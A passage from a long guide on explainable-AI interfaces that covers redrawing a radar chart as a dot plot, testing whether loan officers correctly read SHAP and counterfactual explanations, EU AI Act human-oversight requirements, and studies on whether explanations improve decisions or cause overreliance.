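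The advantage may have come from placing the patients side by side rather than from the circular shape. In a pilot with five people, overlaid polygons did worse than parallel coordinates, with 22% more error and 49% more time in the larger set. The main experiment did not include side-by-side bar charts, which would have separated the effect of shape from that of placement. Mantovani and colleagues' result is a good reason not to overlay polygons, as people often do to compare products.

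The task also explains much of the difference from the other experiments. Participants only had to notice that two shapes looked alike. They didn't need to read numbers, and the displays had no axis labels. Area exaggerates large values, but that mattered less here because participants were comparing shapes, and every patient's shape was distorted in the same way.

### Choosing by task

| Task | Best choice | What to avoid |
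| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a value | A printed number in a table, with a bar if size matters | Making people estimate a distance from the centre |
| Compare options | Bars or dots on one straight scale | Comparing the areas of polygons |
| Match profiles | Small filled polygons side by side, with the same order and scale | Overlaid polygons, or more than a few dozen cases |

Most decisions about a bandit involve reading a value or comparing options. Matching profiles is more common in work like that of the pulp-mill operators, who look for past episodes that resemble the current one. Even then, Mantovani and colleagues recommend showing the exact ranking if the software can calculate which cases are most similar. Radar charts are most useful when nobody can say in advance how much each measurement should count.

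If a client insists on a circular chart, a team can replace the polygon with separate columns or narrow spears that point outwards from the centre, as *The Stellar Chart* suggests. This removes the misleading joining lines, and reordering the variables no longer changes the size of the marks. People still have to compare lengths that point in different directions, so a straight bar chart remains safer.

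### Redrawing Metica's chart

A dot plot can show the same information with one row for each offer. Here, each letter is a group from the coin example:

```
Price    Extra spending per player compared with $0.99 (cents)
         0         30        60        90
$0.99    A
$2.99              B
$3.99
$9.99                                  C
```

All the dots now share a scale, and small uplifts have as much room as large ones. Group A is visible in its own row. The plot can also show a margin of error as a horizontal line through each dot, and use larger dots for groups with more players. Showing twenty offers makes the plot longer without narrowing the rows.

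Changing the scale from percentages to cents also helps. The three groups are equally large, so their gains of 0, 30 and 90 cents average to the bandit's overall uplift of 40 cents per player, from 40 cents to 80. This is a 100% uplift, but the groups' percentage uplifts average 133%.

The baseline still shows zero, so the plot can't help anyone decide which offers to remove. For that, the page needs to compare each group's best offer with its next-best one:

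| Group | Best price | Gain over $0.99 | Gain over the next-best price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $0.99 | 0 cents | 15 cents |
| B | $2.99 | 30 cents | 3 cents |
| C | $9.99 | 90 cents | 60 cents |

Each group is a third of the players, so dividing the last column by three gives the three offers' value gains of 5, 1 and 20 cents. A marketer can see where each gain comes from, and that the original price is worth keeping for players who have never bought anything.

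For three groups, the table is probably enough. For a hundred, the dot plot would show the pattern better, and the table could list the details of the groups the reader selects.

Replacing the circle with rows has some drawbacks. The circle fits many dots into a compact square and may attract more attention. Diehl and colleagues also found that people remember sectors more easily than the rows of a square grid, so readers may be slightly worse at recalling which offer a dot belonged to, although printing the price beside each row should help. Dots with similar uplifts will overlap in a row, so the software has to stack them or move them slightly up or down.

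A team could keep both views. *A Multi-Technique Approach for Improving Summary Polar Diagrams* (Anžel, Yang and Hattab, 2026) links a circular chart of dots to a second plot that shows the same values on straight axes. But the angle in those circular charts represents a measurement, such as the correlation between a climate model and observations. In Metica's chart the angle only separates the offers, and rows can do that just as well.

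## Testing whether people read the interface correctly

Nobody has tested the redrawn version of Metica's chart or the new heading for its value gain column, and either could confuse readers in ways its designer didn't foresee. To test them, a team needs a few of the people who will use the page, questions with known answers, and a scoring key written before the first session.

### Running a test

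The whole procedure fits into about an hour per reader:

1. Recruit people who do the job. A page for loan officers needs loan officers, because their knowledge of lending can both help and mislead them.
2. Give them only the introduction that ordinary users will get.
3. Let them explore the page while thinking aloud. The tester doesn't explain or correct anything.
4. Ask them to define each number and say what it is compared with. This comes before the tasks, because the wording of a task can give the meaning away.
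5. Set tasks with known answers, based on decisions the readers make at work.
6. Show them a page with a planted fault and record whether they notice it.
7. Score the answers against the key.
8. Revise the page and repeat the test with new people, since the first group has already learned what the numbers mean.

Baghele (2021), in *Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, followed much of this procedure at the Dutch bank ING. Baghele contacted 148 people to get 14 participants. Four gave interviews about their work, and the other ten looked at SHAP or GAM charts of a credit-risk model and answered questions aloud. The spoken answers revealed more about their reasoning than typed ones would have.

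Baghele had put several faults in the data. Nine of the ten data scientists noticed a spike in a chart, caused by filling missing values with the average. Two noticed that a pair of columns held the same information. Only one noticed the duplicate categories, one the arbitrary groupings and one the outliers. A tester who had planted only the spike would have concluded that they were very good at finding faults, so a test should include several kinds.

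Baghele also avoided the census data from Kaur and colleagues' similar study because the tools' tutorials feature it. Someone who knew the original data could have found the changes from memory without reading the charts.

A test should also include some pages without faults. Otherwise, a reader who is suspicious of everything gets a perfect score. The tester should plant faults only in invented cases and reveal them at the end of the session.

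The questions also need piloting, because participants can misunderstand a question as easily as a chart. If researchers scramble a chart's labels, as Kaur and colleagues did, a participant who says nothing may have missed the fault or may not have realised they were meant to look for faults. Asking "Does anything here look wrong to you?" after a few minutes helps to show which.

### Interviews, observation and surveys

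Three of Baghele's four interviewees said they looked for outliers or anomalies. In the later sessions, one data scientist in ten noticed the outliers. These were different people, and they had an hour, which Baghele acknowledges is much less time than they would normally spend on a new dataset. Still, a team that had only done the interviews could easily have assumed that data scientists would notice outliers.

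Interviews are best for finding out what people want from an interface, which words they use and what has gone wrong before. They are less reliable for finding out what people do, because people can easily leave out their habits.

Researchers who observe officers at work can see when one copies a single number into a spreadsheet, asks a colleague what a heading means or never scrolls down to the chart. But an observer may wait weeks for a case in which the page matters, and a correct decision doesn't prove that the officer read the page correctly. Researchers can present such cases on demand in a session with set tasks, but the session makes people more attentive than usual.

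Surveys measure how common a misreading is. An interview may reveal that one marketer mistakes value gain for a comparison with the original price, while a survey of 200 can show whether 10% or 60% do. Surveys don't allow follow-up questions, so the team must already know the likely misreadings to list them as answers. It makes sense to interview first and survey later, if there are enough users to survey.

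### Questions the chart can't answer

Some readers understand everything a chart shows but also infer things it doesn't show. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested for this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, 79% of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw explanations of a model that predicts whether a person has a high or low risk of disease from seven facts about them, including glucose level and body mass index (BMI).

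For 101 participants the model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and for the other 99 it was a decision tree. Both are simple enough for the researchers to check every explanation against the model, so unfaithful explanations can't account for wrong answers. Everyone saw four explanations in random order, each for a different disease and person:

- a bar chart of how much the model relies on each input overall
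- a coloured map of how one person's prediction changes as two inputs vary and the other five stay fixed
- a counterfactual explanation in a sentence
- the model itself, as an equation with a table of weights or as a tree diagram

Participants marked two statements about each explanation as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement was about something the explanation showed. With the map, for example, the statement might be that raising this person's glucose to 150 and BMI to 40 would change the prediction to high risk. The other was about something the explanation left out, such as whether glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven inputs. The map can't show this, because the researchers had picked its two inputs at random from those the model used.

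Participants correctly judged statements about what the explanation showed 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. They did worse with all four on statements about what was missing, where the best result was 39%, with the counterfactual, compared with 33% for random guessing. "Cannot infer" was the correct answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it less than twice on average.

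Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest to understand are also the most misleading. Participants rated the map and the bar chart easiest, and they read too much into each more often than into the counterfactual. The fairest comparison is between the map and the counterfactual, because both came with the same statement about glucose and BMI.

The model itself is an exception to this pattern. Participants found it hardest to understand, yet they read too much into it more often than into the counterfactual, and not significantly less often than into the two easy charts. Prior knowledge may also have affected the result for the bar chart. Its extra statement was that raising BMI and another input would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart showed only how much each input mattered, not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, but anyone who knows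 that obesity raises the risk of diabetes would be tempted to answer "true".

People were only slightly less confident on the questions they couldn't answer from the explanation, averaging 67 out of 100 compared with 72 on the other questions. When the explanation was the bar chart or the model itself, those who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. The difference was not significant for the other two explanations. A tester who watches for hesitation will therefore miss many of these mistakes.

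The most useful result for anyone writing a test is that participants who did well on what the explanations showed did no better on what the explanations left out. If a test asks only about what a page shows, readers could score well even though most of them hold false beliefs about the page. The test has to include some questions whose correct answer is "You can't tell from this page", and enough answerable ones that nobody can score well by choosing that option every time.

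Xuan and colleagues suggest pairing one explanation with another that shows what the first leaves out, for example by putting the bar chart of overall importance beside a counterfactual. They doubt that listing a chart's limitations would be enough, since there is no end to what a chart doesn't show. They didn't test either approach.

### A sample test for a loan officer

Suppose an officer's page shows a refused application like this, with invented numbers:

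| | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Average applicant | 0.50 |
| Income | −0.15 |
| Savings | −0.10 |
| Years in current job | +0.12 |
| Existing debts | +0.08 |
| **This applicant** | **0.45** |
| Needed for approval | 0.60 |

The middle rows are SHAP values. The sentence underneath is a counterfactual explanation: "With savings of $14,000 instead of $4,000, and everything else the same, the model would have approved this application."

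The test has ten questions. For the last five, the officer chooses between "yes", "no" and "You can't tell from this page".

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a value | 1. What score did the application get, and what did it need? | 0.45 and 0.60 |
| | 2. Which input lowered the score most? | Income |
| Saying what it means | 3. What does the −0.15 beside income mean? | Her income accounts for a 0.15 reduction in her score, compared with the average applicant's |
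| | 4. What is the 0.50? | The average score of all applicants |
| | 5. What does the sentence about savings assume about the rest of the application? | Nothing else changes |
| Drawing conclusions | 6. Did her savings lower the score more than her income did? | No |
| | 7. With savings of $14,000 and no other change, would the model have approved her? | Yes |
| | 8. With an average income and no other change, would her score have reached 0.60? | You can't tell |
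| | 9. With savings of $16,000 and no other change, would the model have approved her? | You can't tell |
| | 10. Are people who have been in their jobs longer more likely to repay? | You can't tell |

Question 8 is designed to detect officers who misread the SHAP value as showing what would happen if the income changed. They will answer "yes" because adding 0.15 to 0.45 gives exactly 0.60. Question 6 detects anyone who assumes that savings must have been the main problem because the advice mentions them.

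Question 3 needs the most detailed key because people will answer it in their own words. It could be worth two points, one for saying that her income lowered the score and one for naming the average applicant as the comparison. "Her income dragged her down compared with a typical applicant" gets both points, and "Income was bad" gets one. "She'd have scored 0.60 with a better income" gets none, even though it mentions income and the right amount.

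A stricter or looser answer key can change the result a great deal. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, counting correct but incomplete answers would have roughly quadrupled the pass rate on the score axis. Two people should score the answers separately and discuss any differences, preferably without knowing which version of the page each reader saw.

The team should report the results for each question separately. An officer who gets only questions 8 and 9 wrong scores well overall but may give customers bad advice. A mistake on question 4 does less harm if the officer never has to explain the average. The team can set a higher pass mark for the questions that matter most, as long as it does so before seeing the answers.

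After these questions, the officer could look at three more applications. In one, the labels for income and savings are swapped, so savings appear to give a large boost to a customer who has almost none. In another, the rows don't add up to the final score. The third has no fault.

An auditor would need other questions, such as whether the model treats two groups of applicants differently. *Maxplain* (Deb, 2023) sets out tests for explanation tools, with separate questions for judging what a model can do, making a decision with its help, and learning about the subject. An interface can work well for one of these purposes and badly for another.

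### Feeling able to predict the system

It would be much quicker to ask officers whether they understand the page, but the answer would measure only their subjective understanding.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a scale to measure how well people feel they can predict what a system will do. They began with 60 candidate statements and used expert reviews, interviews and a trial with 200 people to reduce them to six. One of the six is "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." People rate each statement from 1 to 7, and the score is the average.

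The researchers then compared how well people felt they understood a program with how well they could predict its answers. Another 200 people saw how a simple program classified 20 restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program added up scores for individual words and handled negation badly, so it classified "Wasn't good..." as positive. It got half of the reviews wrong. Participants then predicted how it would classify new sentences before filling in the scale.

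The correlation between feeling able to predict the program and predicting it correctly was 0.05, which is close to none. Different things affected each of them:

| Change | Feeling able to predict | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highlighting important words in the text, instead of showing the same information as bars | Higher | No significant difference |
| Adding randomness to the program | No significant difference | Lower |

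A team that relied on ratings would choose the highlighted text, even though people who read it were no better at predicting the program. The team would also fail to notice that a system had become less predictable. The evidence on randomness is more limited, because only 25 people saw each of the two random versions, and none of them saw explanations.

In a statistical model that included trust and other factors, people who felt better able to predict the program did predict it somewhat better, while people who trusted it more did worse. But a team looking at a single officer's rating can't separate these influences, and the plain correlation shows that the rating alone is weak evidence of how well the officer can predict the program.

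In the earlier trial, where a fictional system sorted coloured shapes into two classes, people's ratings did reflect how predictable the system was. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people judging reviews relied on their own sense of whether a sentence was positive, which made the program seem familiar, whereas people have no such sense about coloured shapes. If this explanation is right, professionals are at particular risk because they have strong opinions about most cases they see. A test for loan officers should therefore ask them to predict the model's decisions, and include applications where the model disagrees with ordinary lending judgment. An officer who predicts only sensible decisions may be relying on their knowledge of lending and know very little about the model.

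Ratings are still worth collecting alongside the answers. Officers who get most questions right but find the page confusing may stop using it. If they feel sure but get question 8 wrong, the page needs changing before anyone relies on it.

### How many readers a test needs

Suppose three out of three readers answer a question correctly. If a share p of all readers would get it right, the chance of three correct answers in a row is p × p × p. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.37:

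0.37³ ≈ 0.05

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% one-sided confidence, with a page that only 37% of readers understand. Ten correct answers out of ten would raise that lower limit to 74%. To show that at least 90% of readers get a question right, a team needs 29 correct answers out of 29, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If one reader gets it wrong, the team needs 45 correct answers out of 46. The team has to choose the number of readers in advance, because anyone who keeps testing until the result looks good will eventually get one by luck.

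A good page can easily fail a test this strict. If 95% of readers understand it, the chance that 29 in a row will answer correctly is only 23%. The target also has to apply to each question separately, because if readers have a 90% chance of getting each of ten questions right, and their answers are independent, only 35% will get all ten right.

The same arithmetic gives the chance that at least one reader in a test will run into a problem:

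| Share of readers with the problem | 3 readers | 10 readers | 29 readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in two | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| One in three | 70% | 98% | Over 99% |
| One in ten | 27% | 65% | 95% |

Three interviews will probably reveal a problem that affects half of all readers but miss one that affects a tenth. Metica's interviews could therefore have missed several less common misreadings.

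Comparing two designs takes many more people. If 60% of readers understand the old heading and 80% understand the new one, a team needs about 160 readers, 80 for each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies can spare that many loan officers for a test.

All these figures assume that the readers are a random sample of the people who will use the page. Three volunteers from one office may share the same training and misunderstandings. But a company where only six people use the page can test all six, and then it doesn't need to estimate how its staff read the page, at least until somebody new joins.

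### What a small study can establish

Small studies are much better at showing that a page fails than that it works. None of Metica's three interviewees could define "expected benefit". By the same calculation as before, and with the same assumption about sampling, at least 37% of similar readers would also be unable to define it. That estimate is precise enough to justify rewriting the heading. If all three had succeeded, the company would still have known very little about whether other readers understood the term.

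Interviews can also show why people misread an interface. A survey might have recorded the answers of Metica's interviewees only as three wrong answers among hundreds. In conversation, they first guessed that the column compared each offer with the baseline. That guess suggests what a new heading has to make clear, and the team can include it as a wrong option in a later survey.

Baghele makes a similar case for using fewer participants than Kaur and colleagues. With 14 people, each had time to answer in depth. One participant, puzzled by the spike in the chart, proposed removing that part of the data and refitting the model. Baghele counted this as a good answer, although the participant hadn't identified the cause. The same participant would probably have failed a multiple-choice question about the cause.

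Several small rounds are usually a better use of fifteen readers than one large round if the team can revise its page quickly. Five readers have an 87% chance of revealing a problem that affects a third of users. Once the team has fixed it, the next five may get far enough to find another problem. The results of different rounds can't simply be added together, because each group saw a different page. If the page will support decisions about thousands of people, the final version deserves a larger test of its own.

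### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will soon require human oversight of high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring, hiring and some medical purposes. Companies that provide these systems must supply them in a way that enables overseers "to correctly interpret" their output, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Overseers must also be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces the full article.

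The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it concerns what the system enables people to do, so the article sets no minimum score for a comprehension test. The organisation that uses the system also has duties, so a bank can't assume that buying a well-designed page is enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) explains that Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

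The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product-safety laws. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

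Guidance on how to prove compliance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) explain which systems count as high-risk but leave the requirements to later guidelines. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Researchers have begun to suggest checks on human oversight. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes confirming that an operator can take control at any time, assessing whether operators can supervise the system and intervene, and making sure the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements. A bank could pass all of these checks even if its officers misread every SHAP value they were shown.

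Langer and colleagues describe two extremes in assessing human oversight. At one extreme, an auditor could work through a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training. This takes few resources, but it can't show that the training worked. At the other, researchers could have overseers monitor a system for a set period and record whether they catch and correct its bad outputs. That gives much better evidence, but it takes time and expertise that a small company may not have, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running a study when a checklist leaves doubts. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

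A comprehension test like the one for loan officers falls between these extremes. It shows whether officers read the page correctly, but gives little evidence of whether they would override a bad decision when busy. A bank that runs one should keep the version of the page tested, the questions, the answer key, the answers to each question and a note of what it changed in response. No regulator has promised to accept these records, but they would be stronger evidence than a signed statement that staff have completed their training.

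## Whether correct reading leads to better decisions

A loan officer can read every number in a display correctly and still approve the wrong loans. Understanding the display means being able to say what it shows and leaves out, trusting the system means being willing to rely on it, and agreeing with the system means making the decision it recommends. A new chart can improve understanding, trust, agreement or the quality of decisions without improving the other three.

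*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes an experiment on how explanations affect clinicians' acceptance of a system's advice. For each of several short written cases, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations made a decision, saw the system's advice and decided again. They accepted the advice more readily when it came with an explanation in clinical terms than when it came alone or with SHAP values. They also accepted it more when they trusted the system and found it usable. Accepting advice helps patients only if the advice is right, so the result doesn't show that they would have received better treatment.

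Trust is no better as a measure of decision quality. Schuff and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred and trusted an interface that led them to perform worse. People can also decide well without using the explanation, as some healthcare workers may have done with the diabetes dashboard.

### How an average can hide overreliance

Suppose a bank tries two pages on 100 loan applications whose correct answers it knows. The system is right about 80 of them. With invented results, the officers' decisions look like this:

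| | System right (80 cases) | System wrong (20 cases) | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page A | Follow 72, override 8 | Follow 10, override 10 | 72 + 10 = 82 |
| Page B | Follow 78, override 2 | Follow 16, override 4 | 78 + 4 = 82 |

Officers make 82 correct decisions with either page, but they catch half of the system's mistakes with page A and only a fifth with page B. If the system gets worse and is right about only 60 applications, and officers still follow it when it is right and override it when it is wrong at the same rates, they make 74 correct decisions with page A and about 67 with page B.

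*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for skin diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published the paper in August 2026 under a different title. In one part of the experiment, 623 members of the public each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heatmap of the important areas, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

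| What people saw | Change in accuracy, all cases | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

People had the highest average accuracy with the written explanation, although a direct comparison of the four versions found no significant difference in overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong, the written explanation reduced accuracy significantly more than the bare prediction did. Its average was still the highest because the AI was usually right. If people responded the same way to a weaker AI, the written explanation would lose its advantage over the bare prediction once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

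The explanations rarely invented features. More often they cited a real criterion, such as an uneven border, that the image only partly met. Someone without medical training is unlikely to notice this. The language model was GPT-4V, which is now old, and the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. A newer model might write more accurate explanations, but they could also be more persuasive when the prediction is wrong.

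### Whether expertise protects people

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. Without the AI, the doctors' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong predictions from the AI had almost no effect on their accuracy. The researchers conclude that expertise protected them, but the doctors were so rarely right on their own that bad advice could hardly lower their scores.

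A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. However, the researchers called people "deferential" if they gave correct answers only when the AI was right, which would include a doctor who ignored the AI and didn't recognise the diseases it got wrong. That makes it less surprising that deferential people scored lower before they saw any advice.

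The doctors' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the written explanation. Zewe reports in an MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians did best without an explanation. However, the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268). With the written explanations, doctors' confidence also matched their accuracy better than it did without AI.

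A smaller study, *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026), compared two interfaces for the same kind of model. Seventeen clinicians used them to assess patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One interface was structured, with a fixed summary of the important inputs and a written clinical interpretation. The other was exploratory and let clinicians question the model in several ways. Each clinician saw three cases with each interface, and the system was wrong in one of the three.

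Accuracy was 72.5% with the structured interface and 74.5% with the exploratory one, a difference of one decision in 51. Yet 65% of clinicians resisted the wrong prediction with the structured interface, compared with 47% with the exploratory one. The whole difference came from people with less experience of intensive care:

| | Structured | Exploratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced in intensive care | 86% | 86% |
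| Less experienced | 50% | 20% |

These percentages correspond to six of the seven experienced clinicians in both columns, and to a drop from five to two among the ten others. A difference of three people is too small to settle anything, and Fredriksdotter and colleagues didn't test it for significance. The interval around the difference in average accuracy runs from about 16 points in favour of the structured interface to 18 points in favour of the other, so the study can't show that the two are equally good.

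Still, the pattern is worrying because the exploratory interface also raised clinicians' confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. Interactive pages had improved comprehension in Cheng and colleagues' experiment with online workers, but here the extra controls took more time and effort and may have given inexperienced staff more reasons to believe a wrong prediction. Fredriksdotter and colleagues recommend a structured page with the interactive features available on request, which several participants also suggested, but nobody tested this design in the study.

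Explanations don't help every specialist. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that adding explanations to AI predictions raised 76 dermatologists' accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain. However, accuracy rose for only 34 of them, stayed the same for 22 and fell for 20.

Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, found that explanations didn't improve 87 optometrists' decisions on glaucoma referrals. The optometrists were right 51% of the time alone and 60% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. With the AI, they made about 40 mistakes per 100 cases, compared with the AI's 20, so at least half of their mistakes must have come from overriding it when it was right. Explanations added to the model afterwards didn't solve that problem, and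 they made people more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

### Good reasons for a wrong answer

An explanation can make true statements and still support a wrong decision. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Fool Me Once?* with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's advice came with a heatmap, a written explanation, both or neither. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct.

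When the AI was wrong, a poor explanation could help people notice the mistake. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested that part of a lung had collapsed, and its weak explanation alerted clinicians to the error. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs but gave an explanation that the radiologists had rated highly, and more people accepted the diagnosis. When the AI was right, bad explanations led people to reject its advice.

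Text explanations alone caused significant overreliance. Adding a heatmap reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the three explanations. By December 2025, Xu and colleagues had also found that written explanations caused overreliance among the public but not among doctors, though they didn't test text and heatmaps together.

Loan officers face the same difficulty with a contribution chart. The chart may correctly show that an applicant has large debts and a new job, and both may seem like sensible reasons to refuse her. The refusal can still be wrong, perhaps because the debts are a mortgage on a house she has just sold. An officer who checks only whether the reasons are plausible will miss this.

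### What the studies add up to

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. People who saw AI predictions with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who saw only the predictions by 0.09. With a difference of 0.09, the average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people who saw only the predictions, where 50% would mean no benefit.

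Even that figure may be too high. In studies with a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the overall gain to 0.07, just short of significance.

Haag also separated the explanations by type. Those that show how much each input contributed, including SHAP charts, produced a gain of 0.11. Similar examples produced a gain of 0.07 and counterfactuals a change of −0.02, but neither effect was significant. The three types didn't differ significantly, so these results are not a good reason to choose a contribution chart over a counterfactual. The meta-analysis covers only accuracy, and it excludes experiments in which people saw explanations after finishing a task to learn for the next one.

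Explanations may be most useful for helping people learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It used a stricter standard than Haag, comparing people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, people working with AI did worse.

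Only 10 of the 74 studies included a condition in which people learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the person and the system together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 standard deviations better, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may have been no gain. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

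If Berger and colleagues are right, it is hard for explanations to improve lending decisions, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a customer repays and never learns whether a refused applicant would have. A bank could partly make up for this by having officers practise regularly on old loans with known outcomes, showing them the model's score and chart before the outcome. But these would all be approved loans, so officers would learn less about applicants like those the bank turns away.

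### Explanation charts in real work

Most of these experiments used photographs or written cases, with no patient waiting and no colleague to ask. Nagendran, Festor and Faisal (2024) point out that few evaluations of explanations have observed doctors in realistic settings. The review *From explainability to clinical actionability* reports that explainable AI methods are common in research on hormonal diseases but have rarely been shown to improve decisions in everyday work.

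*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a system that recommends insulin doses and shows an explanation beside them. Zhongshan Hospital put it into use in December 2022. To test its effect, the researchers gave eight clinicians the records of forty patients and compared their doses with those of an expert panel. The improvement was slight and not statistically significant. A test with eight clinicians could detect only a large effect, and agreement with a panel on paper doesn't show that the doses would keep patients' blood sugar under control.

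Metica's dashboard was also in commercial use, but that shows only that someone wanted it. Maher and colleagues didn't report whether studios with the dashboard made more money from their bandits than studios without it.

A bank could learn more by showing the chart to a random half of its officers for a few months. It would record the system's recommendation, the officer's decision and, for approved loans, whether the customer repaid. Refused applicants leave no repayment record, the same gap as in a bandit's logs. Senior staff could review a random sample of those refusals without seeing the system's score. Their judgment may be wrong, but it would show whether officers with the chart let through more refusals that the reviewers find doubtful.

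### The case for showing explanations

Explanations are most likely to help when they make a prediction easier to check. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), manufacturing experts saw an AI prediction either alone or with a heatmap. The heatmap cut the median error rate by a factor of five. If the heatmap highlights a spot where the expert can see no fault, the expert has a good reason to overrule the AI. A five-fold reduction can involve few decisions if errors were already rare, but the result is still far better than the average in Haag's meta-analysis.

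Seeing bad reasons for a wrong answer may even help people find the right one. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of radiology reports, found that when both the reader and the AI were wrong, readers moved towards the correct answer after seeing the AI's explanation. Kayser and colleagues found a similar result for poor explanations. Neither effect helps much when the explanation of a mistake is convincing.

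Checking an explanation also requires knowledge. The heatmaps in Xu and colleagues' experiment didn't protect the public from wrong predictions, probably because people couldn't tell whether the highlighted part of a mole was suspicious. An officer can't check a bar for income by looking at it, the way an inspector can check a scratch on a machine part, so the page would have to show the payslip or debt record behind a bar.

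Explanations may also be useful for appeals and audits, even if they don't make the officer's first decision more accurate. A customer who reads "with savings of $14,000 instead of $4,000" may realise that the bank has missed one of her accounts, and ask it to correct the record. An auditor may see that a model relies on sex or postcode. Kaufman and colleagues found that people who understood a biased model trusted it less, and Kaur and colleagues found a link between reading charts accurately and being less willing to deploy a model. Both findings support using explanations in audits. Haag's small average effect isn't evidence against either use, because the experiments in that meta-analysis didn't measure successful appeals or the discovery of a biased model.

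Accuracy also misses some of what experts want from a tool. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, watched 25 physicians think aloud about complex sepsis cases with eight kinds of AI information, such as unusual facts about the patient or what other doctors had done. Besides leading physicians to accept or reject a recommendation, some of the information helped them resolve contradictions or consider another treatment. In sepsis, nobody may know at the time which treatment is best, so decisions can't always be scored. This makes such benefits hard to prove, and a doctor who considers more alternatives can still choose a worse one.

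### The case against them

The case against explanations is that they persuade people without helping them tell good advice from bad. In Xu and colleagues' public experiment, written explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong predictions, and Gomez and colleagues found more overreliance without any gain in accuracy. Across studies, the best estimate of the gain is so small that it may disappear in careful experiments. If most of the benefit comes from the prediction, a bank could show only the prediction and spend the money saved on a better model.

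Explanations also take time to use. Clinicians took longer with Fredriksdotter and colleagues' exploratory interface, and *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines both efficiency and diagnostic accuracy in ophthalmologists' work. An extra minute per application may be worthwhile if it helps officers catch serious mistakes, but not if it only makes them more confident.

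This argument is strongest for staff who handle one case after another and have no independent way to check the system. It is weaker for auditors, who look for patterns across many cases and have time to investigate them. A bank could reasonably give its auditors detailed charts and its officers a score, the customer's records and a short reason they can pass on.

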